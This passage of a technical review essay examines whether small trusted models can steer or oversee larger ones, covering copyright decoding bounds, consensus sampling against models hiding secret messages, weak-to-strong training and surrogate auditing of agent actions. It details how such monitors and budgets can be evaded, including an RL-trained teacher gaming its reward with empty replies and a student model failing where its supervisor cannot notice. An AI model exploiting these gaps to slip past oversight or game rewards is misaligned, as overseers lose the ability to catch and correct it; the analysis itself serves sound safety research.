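A stricter rule that requires some agreement between the models also blocks useful guidance. Gan and colleagues accepted the guide's suggestion only if it was among the generator's top candidates and the guide was more confident than the generator. On the maths sample, this cut accuracy from 58% to 45% when a Llama model guided another Llama model, and from 66% to 41% for a pair of Gemma models.

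Another option is to prompt the reference model for a verdict instead of relying on the likelihood of the text. In one test in *Proxy Confidence*, a 32B model gave a one-token verdict on whether another model's actions were correct. The probability of that token ranked a correct action above an incorrect one 89% of the time, compared with 79% for the acting model's self-assessment. The verdict was much weaker at detecting calls to the wrong function, where it scored 59%, compared with 68% for a method that compared the likelihoods of several alternative tools.

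Zhang and colleagues' training addresses the cause by making the reference model familiar with the kind of prefix it will have to read. It made Qwen3-4B much better at finishing another model's solutions, but 6.6 points worse when working alone. The training requires problems with checkable answers, and an operator might have to repeat it for each new generator.

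## What can a reference model's probabilities guarantee?

Good average results on a test can't rule out rare bad answers. A few methods provably limit how often bad answers occur, however the generator behaves, but all of the proofs assume that at least one reference model is safe.

The idea comes from work on copyright, because a model trained on copyrighted books may repeat passages from them. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares such a model with a safe one trained without the book in question. The safe model could reproduce a long passage only by chance, so a model whose probabilities stay close to the safe model's is also unlikely to reproduce it. The paper calls this closeness near access-freeness. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work, its output distribution is within k bits of that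 of a model trained without the work.

There are two ways to measure the k bits. Under the worst-case measure, no answer may be more than 2^k times as likely as under the safe model. The same limit then holds for any set of answers E:

p(E) ≤ 2^k · p_safe(E).

E could be the set of all texts that a court would find too similar to a certain novel. Nobody has to define E in advance, because the limit covers all sets at once. The other measure, KL divergence, limits only the average log-probability ratio. Vyas and colleagues show that it gives a similar bound if the ratio is rarely far from its average.

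To build such a model, they split the training data so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For each answer, they take the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescale these to sum to 1. For the KL version, they use the geometric mean instead. Suppose each model has memorised a different text, which it writes half the time, and the two models are otherwise identical. Each gives the other's text a probability of zero, so the combined model never writes either.

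The guarantee is stronger when the two models overlap more. To calculate the overlap, take the lower of the two models' probabilities for each answer and add these up. The same sum sets the acceptance rate in speculative decoding. Rescaling divides each lower probability by the overlap so that they total 1, which means no answer becomes more than 1/overlap times as likely as it is under either model. The generator and the small tuned model have an overlap of 0.60, so the limit for them is 1.67 times.

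### Anchored Decoding

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, apply near access-freeness to a large generator and a much smaller safe model. The safe model's training data contain only public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method looks for the distribution p closest to the generator's that stays within a budget k_t of the safe model's:

minimise KL(p‖p_gen) subject to KL(p‖p_safe) ≤ k_t.

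The solution is a weighted geometric mean,

p(v) ∝ p_gen(v)^w · p_safe(v)^(1−w),

where w is as large as the budget allows, up to 1. The next table applies this to the four-token example, with the small tuned model as the safe model. The budget is in nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

| Budget | w | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
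| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.52 or more | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

With a budget of zero, the safe model generates the text. Once the budget reaches 0.52, which is the KL divergence from the generator to the safe model, it no longer constrains the generator.

The two models agree closely on many tokens, so a fixed budget per token would often go partly unused. He et al. therefore carry the unused budget forward. With a budget of 0.1 nats per token, if the first four tokens use 0.02 each, the fifth can use up to 0.42. The total over the whole text still can't exceed the per-token budget times the maximum number of tokens.

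He and colleagues also reduce the budget when a prompt looks like the start of a memorised text. Their method calculates the log-probability ratio between the generator and the safe model for each token of the prompt, then averages the five largest positive values. It subtracts this average, called the prefix debt, from the budget before generating the first token. With a debt of 3 nats and an allowance of 0.1 nats per token, the safe model alone writes the first 30 tokens. They added the debt because they found that copying mostly starts near the beginning of a continuation. Removing either the debt or the ability to save unspent budget worsened the trade-off between copying and quality.

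Their main test used Llama 3.1 70B as the generator. They trained TinyComma, a 1.8B-parameter model with the same vocabulary as Llama, as the safe model. They prompted the models with excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and measured copying in six ways. The table shows the best quality each method reached while closing at least 75% of the gap in copying between Llama and TinyComma. Factuality is the share of correct claims in generated biographies, and fluency is another model's rating out of 5.

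| Method | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| TinyComma alone | 0.09 | 3.00 |
| CP-Fuse (balances the two models equally) | 0.20 | 3.21 |
| MemFree (blocks exact word sequences) | 0.37 | 3.18 |
| TokenSwap (takes common words' probabilities from TinyComma) | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

TinyComma, the safe model, gets so few facts right that most of the correct ones must come from Llama. Because TinyComma is so small, generation took only about 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone. A byte-level version also did well with pairs of models that have different vocabularies.

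The method can't distinguish memorised prose from rare knowledge. In both cases the generator assigns a high probability to a token that the safe model gives a low one, so limiting copying also suppresses some obscure facts. He et al. found that using a more capable safe model reduces this loss of facts.

### What a budget buys

A budget of 0.1 nats per token sounds strict, but over 200 tokens it adds up to 20 nats. Suppose the safe model would write a certain passage with probability p, and the steered model writes it with probability q. If the total KL divergence is at most K, then

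q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

This holds because reducing every possible text to "the passage" or "anything else" can't increase the divergence. The terms that involve only q add up to at least −ln 2, and −(1 − q) · ln(1 − p) can't be negative. Dropping the second and using the lower limit for the first gives

q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

If the safe model gives a passage probability p = e^−100, far too unlikely to appear by chance, a KL divergence budget of 20 nats guarantees only that the steered model's probability q is at most about 21%. This bound is weak because KL divergence is an average. A model could write the passage in a fifth of its answers, at about 100 nats each, and still stay within the budget by behaving exactly like the safe model in the rest.

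Under the worst-case measure, also called the Rényi divergence of infinite order, a budget of 20 nats means that the steered model's probability for any passage is at most e^20 times the reference model's. A passage with probability e^−100 under the reference model therefore has probability at most e^−80 under the steered model.

The KL bound tightens only slowly as passages get rarer. If the safe model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of e^−3, the passage has a probability of e^−600, but the KL bound still allows the steered model to write it up to 3.4% of the time. Both bounds soon become useless for the e^−100 passage as the budget grows. He and colleagues tried allowances from 0.1 to 20 nats per token, and at 1 nat per token neither bound rules out writing that passage every time.

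Anchored Decoding protects against verbatim copying better than the general KL bound does, because it enforces the budget for every possible text, not just on average. Suppose the safe model gives each of the 200 tokens a probability of e^−0.5, or 0.61, so the passage again has a probability of e^−100. The steered model makes the passage most likely by spreading its 20 nats evenly, which raises each token's probability to 0.81 but the passage's to only about e^−41. Reaching the 21% figure would require a single token to account for nearly all of the passage's improbability.

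He and colleagues also tested a worst-case version, which caps each token's probability at e^(k_t) times its value under the safe model. With a budget of 0.1 in the four-token example, the probability of A can rise from 0.10 to only 0.11, compared with 0.25 under the KL version. In their tests, the worst-case version had a better trade-off between copying and fluency, but its output was less factual. They prefer KL divergence for copyright because courts usually look at overall similarity rather than single improbable words.

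### Copying that the definition permits

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that a near access-free model can still reproduce its training data word for word. One of the proofs concerns Vyas and colleagues' method of combining two models. In it, the training procedure stores every work in a lookup table, indexed by a description of the work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. A user who enters the description gets the full text.

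Splitting the training data between two models doesn't prevent copying. The model trained on the half containing the work gives the work's text a probability of 1 and every other answer 0. The other model gives that text a tiny probability, as it does any text. Only the copied text has a probability above zero under both models, so taking the lower of the two probabilities for each answer and rescaling gives the copied text a probability of 1. The theorem still holds because the number of bits it allows depends on the prompt and is very large when the two models' distributions barely overlap.

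A fixed limit for every prompt, as in Anchored Decoding, prevents this failure. But Cohen also proves that for any fixed limit, however small, there are models that meet it and still let a user reconstruct the whole training set by asking many questions. If the safe model answers "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, a limit of 0.1 bits lets another model give one of them a probability of 0.536. That model could reveal one bit of a book by which answer it favors. A user who asks about a thousand times and takes the more common answer recovers the bit 99% of the time. The guarantee covers each answer separately, so it doesn't limit how much leaks over many answers.

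These are constructed cases, and Cohen notes that near access-freeness may still protect well in many natural settings. He proposes a definition that covers the user's whole interaction with the model. It requires that a user who would rarely copy a work using a model trained without it also rarely copies it using the real model. He shows that differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example, meets this definition when no copyrighted material appears in more than one training item.

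### Sampling only where models agree

Anchored Decoding requires the operator to know which model is safe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) assumes only that s of the available models are safe, and the operator doesn't need to know which ones. The paper addresses harms that nobody can detect by inspecting an answer, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. The models' probabilities can expose such an answer, because the model that hid the message gives that image a much higher probability than the others do.

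Each round of consensus sampling has three steps:

1. Pick one of the models at random and have it write a complete answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives this answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all of them.

If no answer passes after R rounds, the procedure abstains (gives no answer). The next table treats the four tokens as complete answers from the generator and the small tuned model, with s = 1 and R = 3.

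| Answer | Generator | Small tuned model | Chance of acceptance | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| No answer | – | – | – | 0.06 |

Each round succeeds with probability 0.6, the overlap between the two models. Three rounds therefore all fail with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%.

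Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of harmful answers, the chance of giving one over R rounds is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models. If A is the harmful answer, the limit is 3 × 0.10 = 30%, and the actual figure is 16%. The guarantee is more useful when the safe models almost never do harm. If their average risk is one in a million, three rounds keep the risk to at most three in a million, even if every other model is malicious. The limit holds because, in each of the R rounds, the chance of drawing and accepting a given answer is the average of its s lowest probabilities, which can't exceed its average over the s safest models.

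A small experiment used three sources of images, one of which hid a 20-digit number in each image. Picking a source at random would give a tampered image a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 produced no tampered images in 30 trials per setting, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy, though, because the other two sources were the same model and so overlapped perfectly, and the tampering source gave its own images a probability of 1, which made them easy to spot.

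Separately trained language models overlap much less, especially on long texts. The overlap is at most the sum, over all possible outputs, of the square root of the product of the two models' probabilities. This bound is 0.892 in the four-token example. For 100 independent tokens with the same probabilities, it falls to 0.892¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 100,000. The procedure would then almost always abstain, unless it ran so many rounds that the risk limit became useless. When s = 1, a single malicious model can also eliminate the overlap by giving the other models' answers zero probability, which forces the procedure to abstain.

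Consensus sampling therefore suits short or tightly specified answers best, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. For longer text, Kalai and colleagues suggest having large models pass short hints to a small trusted model, which then writes the answer. They also describe a version that is up to 2^L times more likely to accept an answer. It abstains less often, but its risk limit is 2^L times higher.

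*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a variant that never abstains. After R failed rounds, it returns one of the rejected answers that had the highest chances of acceptance, chosen according to the models' probabilities. This adds a term to the risk limit, equal to the chance that all R rounds fail times the chance that the fallback answer is harmful. In the four-token example, the extra risk is at most 6.4 percentage points. The proof treats this term as negligible because it shrinks as R grows. But with an overlap of 1 in 100,000, all 100 of 100 rounds fail 99.9% of the time, so nearly every answer comes from the fallback, in cases where the original method would abstain because it found no agreement between the models.

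### When the safe model only imitates trusted people

For copyright, a safe model needs only clean training data. Other uses require a model that behaves well, and developers usually get one by training it to imitate people they trust. Michael Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that another model can stay close to this imitator without staying close to the people it imitates.

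Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it can't rule the action out. The KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only about 0.01. If a steered model copies the imitator exactly, its divergence to the imitator is 0, but its divergence to the people is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do. Unlike with distances, two small KL divergences therefore don't guarantee that the third is small. A model that took the action every time would have a divergence to the imitator of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, well within a limit of 20.

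The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. Each explanation has a slightly longer variant in which people behave the same way until some new kind of event happens, then do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the past equally well, so the imitator can't rule out the longer one. Once such an event occurs, a system that pursues a reward can switch to near-maximal reward-seeking while adding only a small, one-off amount of KL divergence. That amount depends mainly on how long it takes to describe the event and the reward, not on what people would actually do or how long the behaviour continues. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep turning up.

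Another experiment tested a less extreme version of the problem with Mixtral, an open model trained only to predict text. One version of it was trained by reinforcement learning to play a teacher and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. The original model served as both the student and the reference. The teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

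The teacher learned to give empty replies because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which made mutual silence a safe way to score. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. After those, the original model assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. GPT-3.5 judged the original model the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version.

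If the original model matched real conversations, a budget of 10 nats would let a teacher always behave this way only if at least about one in 22,000 (e^10) real conversations went like that. Cohen and colleagues find even that implausible, so the teacher had probably moved further from real people than from the model of them. Because the silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, they recommend judging a budget by its total rather than its size per token. Twenty nats over 256 tokens is 0.08 per token, less than the smallest allowance He and colleagues tried.

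The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem. The theorem relies on reward-seeking being simple to describe, but saying nothing is simple for reasons other than its high reward. The teacher was also trained to exploit its budget, whereas a decoding rule such as Anchored Decoding doesn't search for ways to earn a reward that use little of the budget. However, a generator that already behaves badly in some simple way could benefit from the same weakness in the reference model.

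Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps every explanation of the people's behaviour that is still reasonably likely, and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of these explanations. If an action has zero probability under one of them, the imitator gives it zero probability too. As long as the true explanation is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. A model that stays within a KL budget of this imitator is therefore guaranteed to stay within the same budget of the people themselves.

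These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the generator and the small tuned model in the four-token example were the two remaining explanations, it would ask 40% of the time. Michael Cohen and others proved in earlier work that such requests become rare as the imitator learns. However, the ideal version cannot be computed, and nobody has a practical approximation. Using several trained models as the set of explanations might be a step towards one, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the true explanation.

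## Could a weaker model oversee a stronger one by these means?

A developer may trust a small model more than a large one because people can test it more thoroughly, or because it can't do much harm on its own. Weak-to-strong oversight would use the trusted model to supervise the more capable one. The supervisor can't do the stronger model's work itself, but the hope is that it only needs to pick out the right behaviour from what the stronger model can already do. Weak-to-strong search similarly improved a 70B model using guide models that scored far lower.

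In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI argued that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor would then draw out knowledge the stronger model already has, which is easier than teaching it something new.

### Training on a weak model's labels

Burns and colleagues tested the idea through training instead of steering. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see what it could achieve. They then measured how much of the gap between the small model and this copy they could recover using the small model's labels. If the small model scores 60%, the copy trained on correct labels 90%, and the copy trained on the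 small model's labels 75%, the share recovered is one half.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two. Burns and colleagues also added a training term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Results were worse in chess, where the share was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and fell as the student grew. When the task was to predict which ChatGPT reply people preferred, ordinary training recovered only about 10%. This last result matters most here because judging replies is the closest of these tasks to oversight.

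An essay from 2025, also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. The typos follow no pattern the student can pick up, so the student learns the correct spelling. The essay argues that this must eventually stop working, because a strong enough student with enough data can learn to predict the teacher's mistakes too. It also suggests that the student may be limited to the best human performance in its training data, since the weak labels bring out that behaviour. Burns and colleagues similarly worried that a future model trained on human writing may be very good at imitating human errors, whereas their large models had little practice at imitating small ones.

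Theoretical work has made some of these conditions precise. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors. It finds that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, and that training the student for too long makes it fit the supervisor's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies simplified models. In one regime, the student beats its supervisor only if the number of labelled examples falls within a limited range. In another, more labels help if the student is large enough.

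In practice, the results depend a lot on which labels the student is trained on. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a supervisor's internal activations whether the supervisor had answered correctly, then kept only the answers the network rated highest. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of knowledge questions.

| Training labels for the student | OLMo 2, 1B supervising 13B | Qwen3, 0.6B supervising 14B |
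|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Random selection of weak labels | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Weak labels with the highest log-probability | 75.1 | 85.7 |
| Weak labels chosen by the trained network | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Correct labels | 81.2 | 87.0 |

The supervisors themselves scored only 43.1% and 52.6%. In the third row, picking the labels the supervisor gave the highest log-probability per token worked about as well as picking at random, which is discouraging for steering by likelihood. The supervisor's activations held useful information about its mistakes that its output probabilities mostly didn't show. However, the trained network needs correct labels from a similar task, and it became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

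In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to a team of nine Claude agents. The supervisor had 0.5B parameters and the student 4B, and the main task was again to predict people's preferences. Two of the researchers had recovered 23% of the gap after spending seven days tuning existing methods, while the agents recovered 97% in five days. But the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a program that scored them against the true labels, and nobody would have such a program for work that people can't judge. When the researchers applied one of the agents' best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with production training tools, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

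### Why these results don't carry over to steering

Suppose a supervisor labels a certain kind of request correctly 70% of the time, and its errors are random. A student trained on thousands of these labels can learn the majority answer and get nearly every such request right. Steering an answer as it is generated doesn't average out the supervisor's errors in this way. Each mistake enters the text and becomes part of the prefix for later tokens.

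Training and steering differ more in cases beyond the supervisor's ability. During training, the stronger model may learn what the labels have in common and apply it to harder cases, which is the generalisation Burns and colleagues hoped for. In steering, the small models compute the correction on their own. If they can't detect that a passage is harmful, nothing in the formula makes up for that, even if the generator could detect the harm.

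A partial exception is that the generator may continue steered text in the same spirit, as Song and colleagues found with openings, but it is strange to rely on this if the generator is the model people don't trust.

Steering does have an advantage over training, since it doesn't give the generator repeated practice at satisfying a flawed supervisor.

### Training on text from a contrasted pair

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) combines the two approaches. A small model after preference training and the same model before it write text together, and a larger model then trains on that text. At each token the method uses the score

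log p_after(v) − (1 − α) · log p_before(v),

with a plausibility cutoff based on the trained model. At α = 1 this is ordinary decoding from the trained model, and a lower α puts more weight on what the training changed. In the four-token example, α = 0.5 and a cutoff of 0.1 remove D and give A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.54 and 0.37. As under proxy-tuning, C gets the biggest boost.

The larger model first learns to imitate this text. It then goes through a round of preference training, with the contrasted text as the better answer and its own text as the worse one. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

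| Model | Qwen2.5, 3B to 7B | Llama 3, 3B to 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model after preference training | 29.4 | 31.4 |
| Larger model at the start | 32.3 | 28.1 |
| Larger model after imitating the small model's ordinary text | 33.0 | 28.7 |
| Larger model after imitating the contrasted text | 38.7 | 33.7 |
| The same with preference training added | 43.0 | 38.3 |

A comparison of the two imitation rows shows that the contrast adds 5 to 6 points. The larger models also did much better than the small ones used to train them, and their accuracy on grade-school maths changed by less than half a point. Training on the weak model's ordinary output, the most common alternative, lowered their maths accuracy by 4 to 5 points.

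I wouldn't treat the Llama column as strong evidence that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, because the 3B model was the better of the two on this test when training began.

The gains also shrank as the gap in model size widened, with a 1.5B model helping a 7B model less than another 7B model did. This is a problem for oversight, which needs the weaker model to stay helpful as the gap grows.

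### What does transfer

Small models transfer preferences and style to large ones fairly reliably. In *LLMdoctor* (2026), a 7B guide steered Tulu 2 models of 7B, 13B and 70B on AlpacaEval 2. Against a fixed 7B opponent, the steered 70B model won 82.5% of comparisons, effectively the same as the 82.0% won by a 70B model with full preference training.

Operators can also change the supervisor without retraining anything. Ding and colleagues replaced a pair of 1B Llama guides with a pair of 0.5B Qwen guides, and tree search still improved Llama and Tulu generators, as measured by two separate reward models. But the same Qwen guides made Qwen2.5 7B Instruct worse.

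None of this depends on the supervisor's aims being good. The same arithmetic can also weaken restraint that training has given a larger model.

### What a low likelihood means

Suppose the generator writes a proof step and the trusted model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. We can't tell from that probability alone whether the step is wrong or is correct but beyond the trusted model's ability.

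A rule that pulls the generator towards the trusted model therefore makes the generator less capable. Suppose the generator gives the right step a probability of 0.90, the trusted model gives it 0.01, and the only alternative is one wrong step. An equal-weight geometric mean lowers the probability of the right step to 0.23. With three-quarters of the weight on the generator, the probability is still only 0.62, and the chance of getting ten such steps right falls from 35% to under 1%.

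Dividing by the likelihood from an untuned version of the small model avoids much of this loss. If the tuned and untuned models assign the step the same probability, the ratio is 1 and proxy-tuning doesn't penalise it. But the ratio is also 1 for a harmful step when neither small model can recognise the harm. Raw likelihood penalises unfamiliar steps whether they are skilled or harmful, while the ratio penalises neither kind. Changing the formula can't fix this, because the small models lack the information needed to distinguish unfamiliar skill from unfamiliar harm.

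A harmful plan can also consist of ordinary tokens. An agent that leaks a customer database might copy a file, compress it and upload it, all of which honest agents routinely do. In principle, the likelihood of the whole sequence still reflects the plan, because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. A perfect model of trustworthy behaviour would assign the upload a very low probability, given which file the agent had copied. A weak model may not lower the probability at all, or may lower it only slightly. If tuning made each of 200 tokens 1% less likely, the total log-probability ratio would be about −2. If harmless differences between the two small models also shift each token's ratio by about 0.3 at random, those shifts would typically add up to about 4.2 in either direction, enough to hide the signal.

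Supervisors have trouble even in easier cases. The supervisor Zhu and colleagues studied was almost maximally uncertain on most tokens, and Gan and colleagues found that some guides made some generators worse. Consensus sampling does not require recognising harm, but it would almost always abstain on long answers from separately trained models.

### Asking for a verdict instead

*Proxy Confidence*, a study from Amazon, compares likelihood and judgement as ways to score an agent's actions. An open model, the surrogate, receives the same request and tool descriptions as the agent, along with the action the agent proposes. The likelihood score is how likely the surrogate finds the values the agent filled in, such as a date or an amount. For the judgement score, the surrogate is asked whether the action is correct, and the score is its probability of answering yes.

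The table shows how often each score ranks a correct action above a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The surrogate was a 32B Qwen model, and the agent was a closed commercial model.

| Test | Verdict | Likelihood | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in everyday apps (AppWorld) | 0.894 | – | 0.788 |
| Function calls (BFCL), basic | 0.733 | 0.633 | 0.703 |
| Function calls, long | 0.719 | 0.640 | 0.682 |
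| Function calls, version 3 | 0.711 | 0.549 | 0.636 |
| Parallel function calls | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.577 |
| Nested function calls (NESTFUL) | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.620 |
| Function calls with a required value missing | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.528 |
| Single function calls (xLAM) | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.710 |

The verdict scored higher than the likelihood on four of the seven tests that allow both, sometimes by a wide margin. Likelihood did better on nested calls and missing values, where the mistake is usually in one value. The verdict's 0.720 on single calls is fragile because it fell to near chance when the researchers compared only the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

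Likelihood can even favor the wrong action. Suppose a customer asks for a refund in Swiss francs and the usual currency is dollars. The surrogate might give "USD" a probability of 0.30 and "CHF" 0.20, so the wrong action scores higher. One remedy is to score the values again with the request hidden and compare the two probabilities for each. If "USD" then gets 0.60 and "CHF" 0.01, the request has halved the probability of dollars and made francs 20 times as likely. This correction raised the score from 0.549 to 0.714 on version 3 of the function calls, but lowered it from 0.643 to 0.554 on nested calls.

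If wrong actions tend to get higher likelihoods than right ones, an operator can reverse the likelihood score, but needs labelled examples to know when to do so. With the direction set correctly, averaging the verdict and likelihood rankings was never more than 0.019 below the best available score on the six tests compared. Using either ranking alone could fall 0.17 or more below it.

Surrogate size affected the verdict more than the likelihood score. On likelihood, a 14B surrogate matched the 32B one to within 0.015 in all six comparisons. On the verdict, the 32B model was significantly better in six of nine. For example, when the agent had no suitable function available, the score fell from 0.629 with the 32B surrogate to 0.509 with the 14B. The verdict, often the more useful score, therefore got worse with the weaker supervisor. But only two sizes were tested, neither of them small, so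 the evidence for a trend is suggestive at best.

These scores are good enough to decide what a person should review first, but not to approve actions without human review. On single function calls, accepting only the half that the surrogate scored highest raised accuracy from 36.7% to 52.4%, so nearly half of the accepted actions were still wrong.

The researchers also showed the scores to the agent as it worked. On command-line tasks, its success rate rose from 39.9% to 51.8%, compared with 44.0% when it saw random numbers instead. On AppWorld, the real scores raised success from 59.5% to 73.1%, but random numbers raised it to 72.7%. Without the random control, both results would have looked like evidence that the surrogate's judgement helped.

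### Which gaps and faults have researchers tested?

The next table lists some of the widest gaps, with the largest stronger model in each case.

| Study | Weaker model | Stronger model | Method | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 124M | 8B | Choosing passages | Summaries, film reviews |
| Liu and colleagues | 7B | 70B | Proxy-tuning | Instructions, toxicity, maths, code |
| Song and colleagues | 3B | 70B | Writing the opening | Instructions, harmful requests, maths, code |
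| *LLMdoctor* | 7B | 70B | Guided decoding | Instructions |
| Zhu and colleagues | 4M | 8B | Rejecting tokens | Safety prompts, instructions |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | 0.6B | 14B | Training | Knowledge questions |
| *Proxy Confidence* | 14B and 32B | Undisclosed | Auditing actions | Function calls, code |

Parameter counts only roughly indicate the gap in ability between two models, as the Llama pair above shows. Most of the steering tests also measure things a small model can judge fairly well, such as tone, format and obvious harm. On competition maths problems, though, a 1.5B guide must have encountered many mistakes that it couldn't recognise. The published scores don't separate those mistakes from the rest. *Proxy Confidence* studied agents whose mistakes were unintentional, and its claims cover only actions that a reader can judge from the request and the tool descriptions.

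*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing for faults outside the supervisor's knowledge, though it used training instead of steering. Small models labelled which replies were harmless, and larger models were trained on those labels, either alone or with a conflicting aim such as helpfulness. Among the cases that a larger model got right without the conflict but wrong with it, the researchers counted those where the larger model could reach a confidence of at least 0.75 in the right answer, which they treated as knowledge, and the supervisor did not.

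When the models were learning to score replies, this share was around 20% or higher, and in some cases above 50% with the smallest supervisor. It grew as the gap in ability widened. Training only on labels that the supervisor had got right with high confidence didn't reduce it, but passing the supervision through a model of intermediate size partly reduced it.

Yang and colleagues call this deception, but the result doesn't require any intent. Where the supervisor is unsure, its labels only weakly favour the right answer, so a conflicting aim can most easily lead the student to a wrong one. This is bad for oversight whether or not the student intends to deceive, because the failures are concentrated where the supervisor is least able to notice them. Their cutoff also counts cases in which the supervisor favoured the right answer with low confidence, so not all of these failures were beyond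 its knowledge.

None of the steering studies ran the equivalent test. That test would involve giving a generator a known fault, confirming that the small models can't detect it on their own, and then measuring whether steering makes the fault rarer.
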